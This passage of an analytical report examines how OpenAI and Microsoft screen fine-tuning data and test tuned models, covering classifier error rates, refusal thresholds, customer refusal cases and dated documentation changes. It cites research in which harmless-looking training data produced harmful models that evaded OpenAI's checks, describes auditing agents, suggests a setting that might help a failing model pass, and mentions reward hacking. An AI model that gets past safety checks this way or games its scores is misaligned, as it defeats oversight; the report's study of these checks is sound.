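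The lowest score, 0.637 for threatening harassment, is an area under a curve that covers all cut-offs, so it can't be read as a 36% error rate. An error rate applies to a single cut-off, and OpenAI hasn't published the one it uses for training files. Even if precision and recall at that cut-off were known, the false-positive rate would also depend on the share of harmful texts in the test set. Suppose a test set contains 100 harmful texts, and the classifier flags 80 of them plus 20 harmless ones. Precision and recall are both 80%, but the false-positive rate is 2.2% if the set has 1,000 texts in all and 0.2% if it has 10,000.

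The test data also differ from what customers upload. OpenAI ran the evaluations in September 2024 on public data sets, including collections of tweets, hate-speech posts and Reddit comments. The model probably makes other kinds of mistakes on invoices, support conversations and programming tasks. The published scores are for text only, although the model also accepts images.

The detector may differ too, since OpenAI said in 2023 that it used the Moderation API together with a GPT-4 system. The sheet gives no score for the four categories that exist only in the tuned-model test.

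For language models used as moderators, the nearest figures come from OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which introduces two models that classify content according to written policies. In OpenAI's internal moderation evaluation, Safety Reasoner, a model the company uses internally, was right 52.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the larger safeguard model and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counts as right only if it matches the reference labels for every policy in the test. For example, a model with a hypothetical 88% accuracy on each of five policies would score about 53% if its errors were independent. The measure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed violations. OpenAI presents the evaluation as a test of moderation in general, so it is at best indirect evidence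 about fine-tuning checks.

### Microsoft's comparisons with human raters

Microsoft has compared its safety evaluators, which probably resemble its tuned-model test, with human raters. According to its transparency note on these evaluators, people and the software rated the same 500 short English texts for every risk area, as well as 500 samples involving images, on a severity scale from 0 to 7. Microsoft then counted how often the two ratings matched exactly, within one level, and within two levels.

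It reports the results only in words. The match rate was "high" for self-harm and sexual content and lower for violence and for hate and unfairness. Without percentages, it is hard to know what "high" means, especially for the looser counts. Ratings two levels apart can still count as a match, and two raters who picked levels at random would land within two levels of each other 53% of the time. A two-level difference could also put an answer on the wrong side of a blocking threshold.

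Microsoft acknowledges other weaknesses. The people and the software worked from somewhat different guidelines, which explains part of the disagreement. The texts were single exchanges, so the results may not hold for longer conversations. Microsoft also warns that match rates rise when most samples contain no harmful content, because those samples are easy to rate.

An earlier paper by Microsoft researchers, *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), does report how often GPT-4 agreed with human raters. On 266 answers scored from 1 to 5, their scores matched exactly 60% of the time, were within one point 80.5% of the time, and were within two points 93.6% of the time. However, the scores were for groundedness, meaning whether an answer keeps to the documents the model received, which has little to do with violence or hate. The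 researchers called the analysis preliminary and wrote that they still needed to measure how often humans agree with each other.

In the same paper's simulated conversations, three unnamed models produced violent content in 17.1% to 17.7% of samples and hateful content in 13.2% to 14.9%. If Microsoft's fine-tuning test used the same prompts and definitions, a 10% limit for violence would have blocked all three. Magooda and colleagues stress that such rates are relative to the test set, and that a rate of zero would only mean that a model failed none of the tests in it. An "acceptable rate" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the test.

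Microsoft gives no general error rate for its content classifiers, which customers can use as a standalone service. Its *Transparency Note* on Azure AI Content Safety, in a copy from November 2024, says there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because performance depends on the customer's data and use. It advises customers to measure false positives and false negatives themselves, perhaps starting with 50 rows per category, and then adjust the severity level until the balance suits them.

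That argument is reasonable for a tool with adjustable settings, since a publisher of crime novels and a bakery will get different error rates from the same classifier. It is weaker for fine-tuning, where customers can't adjust the thresholds. Microsoft could still publish error rates for a few typical kinds of training file.

Fifty rows is also a small sample. If a check wrongly flags none of 50 harmless rows, its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a customer would need about 3,000 harmless rows with no wrong flags.

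Microsoft also tells customers of its moderation service who suspect an error to confirm it first, for instance by looking at the context of the flagged content. Cohen couldn't have done this because the refusal came without line numbers.

### Why the decision rule matters as much as the classifier

As the formula in the first section showed, customers need the vendor's tolerance for flagged lines as well as its error rate for single lines. The following example, which is arithmetic with assumed numbers, compares several tolerances. A clean file has 1,000 lines, and the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless lines, each independently of the others. On average, it flags one line in such a file. The chance that the vendor refuses the file depends on how many flags it takes:

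| Flagged lines needed for a refusal | Chance that the clean file fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | About one in ten million |

With the same classifier, a clean file can be more likely to fail than to pass, or almost certain to pass, depending on how many flags it takes to fail a file. If the vendor kept the one-flag rule but cut the classifier's false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01% of harmless lines, the clean file would still fail 9.5% of the time. Keeping the original classifier and failing files only at three flags would reduce false rejections slightly more, and it would require no development work.

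The ten-flag rule is less safe, though. If the check catches 90% of harmful lines, a file with five harmful lines would almost certainly fail under the one-flag rule and almost always pass under the ten-flag rule. The vendor would miss 10% of harmful lines under either rule, but the share of files like this one that it missed would rise from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

The one-in-ten-million figure assumes that lines are wrongly flagged independently of each other, but wrong flags in real files would probably cluster. Multiplying the error rates of single lines could therefore give an estimate that is off by many orders of magnitude. To find its real false-positive rate, a vendor would have to measure it on whole files.

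### A rate from outside researchers

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reports the kind of error rate that the vendors' documents lack. Carlini works at Anthropic, but the paper describes an experimental method, not any company's actual checks. The researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigate each fine-tuning job before release. It could read the training file, question the model both before and after tuning, and run a standard set of 330 harmful prompts. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

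The test covered eight models tuned to be harmful and five tuned for ordinary purposes, with 20 separate audits of each, or 260 in all. The cut-off on the risk score was set so that 1% of the audits of ordinary models would raise a false alarm. At that cut-off, 56.2% of the audits of harmful models flagged the model.

| What the auditor could use | Caught with no false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
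|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful prompts only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all tools, accepting a 1% false-positive rate instead of 0% raised the catch rate from 6.2% to 56.2%. A false-negative rate is therefore close to useless without the matching false-positive rate, and vice versa.

The 1% false-alarm rate is shaky because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five ordinary models. The harmful models were deliberately hard to catch, since every line of their training data looked harmless on its own. The auditor would probably do better against less careful misuse.

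The 13 models came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Egler and colleagues write that the models evaded existing defences. OpenAI's checks therefore had at least eight false negatives. That count doesn't give a false-negative rate, because the researchers chose methods they expected to get through.

It is also not always clear what counts as a false positive. Some of the false alarms were for models that an innocent customer might have made, but that had become slightly less safe in training. Flagging such a model is an error if the test is meant to catch bad intentions, but may be correct if it is meant to catch unsafe behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft describe their tests in terms of what the model does, so they would presumably count the alarm as correct, while the customer would probably call it a false positive.

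### The data set that passed and later failed

In October 2025, a customer tuning GPT-4.1 mini reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that the new model had failed OpenAI's safety test. The training data paired requests for data analysis with lists of steps for carrying it out. The customer then repeated an older job whose model had passed, using the same data, settings and seed (a number that fixes the random choices made in training), and the resulting model failed.

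According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had "rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again". Customers might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job, but new jobs should work.

If the customer repeated the job correctly, the verdict can change even when the customer changes nothing. The reply suggests a fault on OpenAI's side, which would make the later failure a false positive. But it doesn't identify the fault, and it refers to OpenAI in the third person, so its writer may not have had inside knowledge. OpenAI could also have changed the test prompts, the grader, the thresholds or the training software.

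Chance is another possible explanation. The seed applies to training and may not control the model's answers during the test. The borderline model in the earlier example, which a 50-prompt test would block 32% of the time, would pass a first run and fail a second about 22% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 saved versions of tuned models, made from two base models and two data sets, and reports that safety scores are inconsistent even when only the random seed or the number of training passes changes.

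The case can't show which verdict was right. The older model may have been slightly unsafe all along, in which case the second verdict corrected a false negative. The case also can't show how common such reversals are, which OpenAI could measure by retesting a fixed set of tuned models after every change to the service.

### What would make a rate checkable

Outsiders can verify an error rate only if they know the test set, the sample size, the threshold, the version of the safety check and the date. The published figures vary in how much of this information they include.

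| Figure | Test set | Sample size | Threshold | Version | Date of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation scores | Public texts, with a link | Not given | None, all cut-offs together | Named | September 2024 |
| Microsoft's safety evaluators | Short English texts and images, not named | 500 texts and 500 image samples per risk area | Matches within 0, 1 or 2 levels | GPT-4o, exact version not given | Not given |
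| Magooda and colleagues | Answers to questions about documents | 266 | Matches within 0, 1 or 2 points | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| Egler and colleagues | 13 tuned models, described one by one | 260 audits | Set for 1% false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 |

An error rate published for one version of a safety check may be a poor guide to a later one, because scores can change a lot between versions. OpenAI reports that adding 69,000 artificial examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

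A checkable statement about upload screening could be as short as this invented example: "In March 2026, version 4 of our screening rejected 12 of 2,000 files that two reviewers had judged acceptable. The files had between 50 and 5,000 lines." The rate of wrongly rejected files in this sample is 0.6%, so the true rate for files of the same kind is probably between roughly 0.3% and 1%. The vendor could keep the number of tolerated lines secret, since a rate for whole files includes its effect, but readers would still need to know whether that threshold had changed since the test.

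Outsiders could estimate how often the checks wrongly refuse harmless files by submitting plainly harmless ones and counting the refusals. If 59 such files all passed, the true refusal rate for similar files would probably be below 5%. The files would have to be of realistic size, since short ones are less likely to be wrongly flagged.

Measuring false negatives from outside is much harder because researchers would have to upload harmful material, which the vendors' rules forbid, so they would need the vendor's permission. Researchers also have little time left to run either kind of test at OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning platform.

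## How OpenAI's and Microsoft's statements changed from 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI published more and more about its test of finished models, but it stopped naming the programs that screen text files before training. Microsoft's statements are harder to follow over time because its safety-evaluation page has no visible revision history, and a single dated copy, from November 2025, isn't enough to show whether the page changed.

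### Two OpenAI launch posts

Launch posts are the easiest texts to compare because they have firm dates. OpenAI's August 2023 announcement, *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, mentions one check, in which two named programs screen the training data. That covers the stage, the checker and the date (points 1, 2 and 10 of the checklist). It also gives a little information about harm categories, because developers could look up those of the Moderation API. The announcement doesn't mention testing the finished model.

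A year later, on 20 August 2024, OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) describes "layered safety mitigations" against misuse of tuned models, such as "continuously" running automated safety evaluations on them and monitoring usage to make sure that applications follow its policies.

By 2026, OpenAI's statement covered two more stages, testing of the tuned model and abuse monitoring. It no longer identified any program used for the checks, referring only to "automated safety evals", so readers could no longer use the program to help work out which categories of harm were checked. It also no longer mentioned the training data. This omission is weak evidence that OpenAI stopped checking the data, because the statement presents the two checks only as examples, and customers were still quoting refusals of their training files in October 2024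 and in 2025.

"Continuously" could mean that OpenAI retests models already in use, or only that it tests each new model as customers create it. In its 2026 guides, OpenAI describes a test that it runs after a job finishes and doesn't mention repeating it. If OpenAI did retest live models in 2024, it has either stopped or no longer tells customers about it. The sentence on monitoring is also more explicit than the later fine-tuning guides, where OpenAI doesn't discuss how it monitors tuned models in use.

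### Image, preference and reinforcement tuning

OpenAI then added three tuning methods, and what it published about training data differs for each.

Customers were training on images by October 2024. The exclusions and list of reasons in OpenAI's undated guide to image training added points 3, 6 and 7 to what it publishes about images, but not point 2.

OpenAI extended preference tuning to the GPT-4.1 models on 4 June 2025, according to its developer *Changelog*. The code example in its guide *Direct preference optimization* uses GPT-4o, so OpenAI probably offered the method for that model earlier. The guide doesn't mention screening training files, so customers can't tell from it whether a harmful answer marked as "non-preferred" would count against the file.

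This guide also describes a setting called beta, a number from 0 to 2 that controls how closely the new model sticks to its previous behaviour. A higher beta might help a model that fails the safety test by preserving more of that behaviour. OpenAI doesn't mention this possibility and suggests only additional training data.

Reinforcement tuning followed on 7 May 2025, according to the changelog. In its guide to this method, OpenAI is more precise than in 2023 about when it screens files (point 1), but it no longer identifies the programs it uses to screen them (point 2).

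The same guide describes a safety check that OpenAI leaves out of its guide to the default method. When a customer pauses a reinforcement job, OpenAI saves a snapshot of the half-trained model, which goes through "a normal safety screening process" before the customer can use it.

### Dating the 13-category table

In copies from 4 June 2026, OpenAI's guides to supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning contain the same table of 13 safety categories and the same surrounding text. Customers can therefore expect the same test with all three methods, which the supervised guide alone doesn't make clear. This text gained OpenAI more points than any other change: harm categories (3), the blocking of a failed model (6) and the message to the customer (7). It also gained part of points 4 and 5, but it gives no numbers for them.

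The table's first appearance is difficult to date. OpenAI links to a version of its Model Spec dated 8 May 2024, so the present text can't be older than that. The changelog has no entry for the table between February 2025 and November 2026, although an entry for 30 April 2025 is blank in the November copy.

The code examples are better evidence of the table's date. In the August 2026 copy of the supervised guide, a sample job has a creation time of 5 May 2025, two days before reinforcement tuning launched. A sample record in the reinforcement guide is dated 8 May. Sample times can be invented (another in the supervised guide is from February 2018, years before the model it names existed), but these two are too close to the launch to be a coincidence. OpenAI evidently rewrote its guides around that launch, and the table probably dates from then or later, though it may also have appeared in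 an older guide that OpenAI has since replaced.

Customers' reports are firmer evidence than the table of when the test was in use. A thread on OpenAI's forum, dated 31 October 2025 in the topic list *fine tuning problems*, is about a job that failed because the model generated unsafe outputs, so OpenAI was blocking models by then.

| Date | OpenAI text | Points gained | Points lost or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
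| August 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo launch post | Starting point: data screening (1), two named programs (2), date and model (10) | 3 to 9 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o launch post | Tuned-model test and abuse monitoring (1) | Data screening (1), named programs (2) |
| October 2024 or later | Guide to image tuning | For images: exclusions (3), dropped examples (6), reasons (7) | Program (2), date (10) |
| May 2025 or later | Guide to reinforcement tuning | Exact timing of data screening (1) | Program (2), harm categories for files (3), date (10) |
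| Probably May 2025 or later | 13-category text in three guides | For finished models: categories (3), blocking (6), notice (7), and part of 4 and 5 | Program (2), date (10) |

OpenAI didn't add an appeal route (point 8) or error rates (point 9) in any of these texts.

### Did the emphasis move from the data to the model?

For supervised tuning, its default method, OpenAI described only the data check in 2023, and its 2026 guide describes only the test of the finished model. The two launch posts show the same change, and a difference in format can't explain it because they are the same kind of document.

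The newer methods are exceptions to this pattern. OpenAI publishes more about the data for image fine-tuning than it ever did for text, and it describes both checks for reinforcement fine-tuning. It has also kept rejecting text training files, as customers reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* and similar threads.

The main change is in what OpenAI tells customers about ordinary text tuning. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that research had shown harmless-looking data can weaken refusals, so it is better to test the finished model than the data. Another is caution about abuse, which an apparent OpenAI employee gave as the reason for the company's vague error messages. A third is that nobody thought to copy the screening passage into the older guide. This last explanation may well be correct, because OpenAI put the table into all three guides but the screening passage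 into only one.

### Dating Microsoft's page

In the November 2025 copy of its safety-evaluation page, Microsoft calls GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 its most advanced models for fine-tuning. Other Microsoft documents help show when it wrote that sentence.

An entry in a July 2024 copy of Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* announces the public preview of GPT-4 fine-tuning. The entry lists several technical additions, such as checkpoints, but does not mention a safety evaluation.

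By October 2024, customers could also tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to a copy of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. The GPT-4o version listed there is from 6 August 2024, so Microsoft must have written or revised the opening of its safety page after that date. Cohen's refusal shows that the data check was running by 14 October 2024. The opening probably dates from the following months, since OpenAI made the newer GPT-4.1 models available for tuning in April 2025.

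Microsoft seems to have kept the "preview" label on its safety evaluation longer than the label's origin would suggest. On the October 2024 list, Microsoft marks only GPT-4 as a preview, so tuning GPT-4o was already a finished product. A year later, Microsoft still called the safety evaluation for GPT-4o tuning a preview, even though customers can't opt out of the evaluation.

With no second dated copy of the safety page for comparison, whether Microsoft changed its four harm categories or its thresholds remains an open question. There are signs that Microsoft left the page alone while the service changed:

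- Its sample refusal is less detailed than the real one that Ayala quoted nine months before the November copy.
- In October 2024 Microsoft supported only text tuning. Azure customers were training on images by 2025, as Veeragoni's reply shows, but the November page doesn't mention images.
- By April 2026 Microsoft was tuning o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which doesn't appear among the three models on the page.

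The last two are losses on points 3 and 10, even if Microsoft deleted nothing. The page was accurate in late 2024 but became incomplete as Microsoft added methods and models. Microsoft may well run the same checks on o4-mini, but customers who fine-tune it can't confirm this from the page.

### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning platform

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI gives the timeline on its deprecations page:

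| Date | Who can still start a fine-tuning job |
|---|---|
| From 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have run fine-tuning before |
| From 2 July 2026 | Only organisations that have sent prompts to a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| From 6 January 2027 | Nobody |

OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the closing in the timeline. In the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer quotes OpenAI's email about it and guesses that the company wants to save money. The word "self-serve" could still allow private arrangements with large customers.

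OpenAI has closed parts of its fine-tuning service before. According to an earlier copy of the deprecations page, OpenAI shut down its original fine-tuning interface in January 2024, along with the models customers had made there. In October 2024 it stopped new training on two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. Both times it pointed customers to newer models they could tune. This time it suggests untuned models as replacements, and its guides don't list any of them for fine-tuning.

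Customers can use their tuned models only as long as the base model exists, and OpenAI is shutting down most of the base models. The August 2026 copy of its deprecations page lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini follow on 14 January 2027, and OpenAI states that tuned versions follow the same schedule. A model trained in the first days of January would therefore run for little more than a week. OpenAI announced the January shutdowns on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models on the same page. Some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that includes tuned models.

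In November 2026, active customers could probably still fine-tune GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4o mini may also have been available. A customer reported a fine-tuning job on it in May 2026, although OpenAI's text guides no longer listed it.

OpenAI's only recent description of how it screens text files is in its guide to reinforcement tuning. The company supported that method only on o4-mini, so customers haven't been able to use it since 23 October unless OpenAI has added another model.

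The wind-down didn't change the safety text. In June 2026, a month after the notice, the full text was still online in all three guides, below a new banner about the closing. The August copy of OpenAI's supervised guide still has a "Safety checks" heading and a sentence telling customers to review the information before launch, but the table is missing, probably for the technical reason described below.

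### Microsoft's plans in 2026

Microsoft was expanding its fine-tuning service when OpenAI announced the closing. On 16 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that customers could train o4-mini from 13 Azure regions at lower prices, and that it would add the rest of its fine-tuning regions by the end of the month. It also let customers use three GPT-4.1 models as graders in reinforcement fine-tuning.

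Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention the data check or the tuned-model test. The word "safety" appears twice, both times as one of several qualities that a customer's own grader might score. Microsoft also warns about reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the customer wanted, and advises customers to inspect outputs throughout training. This advice is sound for quality and could also help with safety, but it doesn't change any of the ten points.

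None of these documents shows Microsoft following OpenAI. Microsoft has extended the tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, and its technical reference *Create a fine-tuning job* was still online in June 2026. The page still being online is weak evidence, since AWS kept Claude 3 Haiku on its list of tunable models for months after closing the model to new jobs.

Microsoft also appears to retire tuned models on a different schedule from their base models, according to a copy of its *Model retirements* on an unrelated website. OpenAI ties the two schedules together. If the copy is accurate, a tuned model on Azure could outlast the same model on OpenAI's platform. In the long run, however, Microsoft can offer customers only the models that OpenAI lets it tune.

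### Why the changes are hard to date

OpenAI edits dated notices without marking the edits, so a notice's date may not apply to all of its text. For example, its deprecations page has a notice dated 22 April 2026 on the retirement of older models. In the June copy, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 mini as the replacement for o4-mini. In the August copy, which has the same date, it recommends GPT-5.6 Terra, which it didn't release until July.

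OpenAI's record of changes is also incomplete. The June copy goes back to 2023, but the November copy lists only upcoming shutdowns. Neither of the changelog's two entries for 7 May 2026, the day of the wind-down notice, concerns fine-tuning. The changelog also has no readable entry for the October 2025 update that, according to a reply in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, fixed a problem with the safety test, though one entry from that month is blank.

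Saved copies can also mislead. The June copy of the supervised guide includes the safety table but not the code examples, which sit behind tabs on the page. The August copy has the code examples but not the table. Most likely, each copying program missed a different kind of folding panel and OpenAI removed nothing. A reader with only the August copy could easily conclude that OpenAI had withdrawn its 13 categories.

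OpenAI has also moved its documentation, so a search for saved copies under the new address would miss anything from before the move. One link in the preference guide still leads to the older site. Microsoft's tuning documents are spread over at least two sites, and the service appears in them as both Azure OpenAI and Foundry. The November 2025 copy of Microsoft's safety page comes from the Georgian edition of the site, though its text is in English. Regional editions may lag behind the main one, so this copy may not match what the main site contained at the time.

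OpenAI handled the update to its GPT-4o launch post better. In May 2026 it added a dated note about the wind-down at the top and kept the original text below, so readers can still see what it wrote about safety in 2024. It hasn't done this for its guides, and it will have little reason to maintain them once the last tuned models shut down in January 2027.
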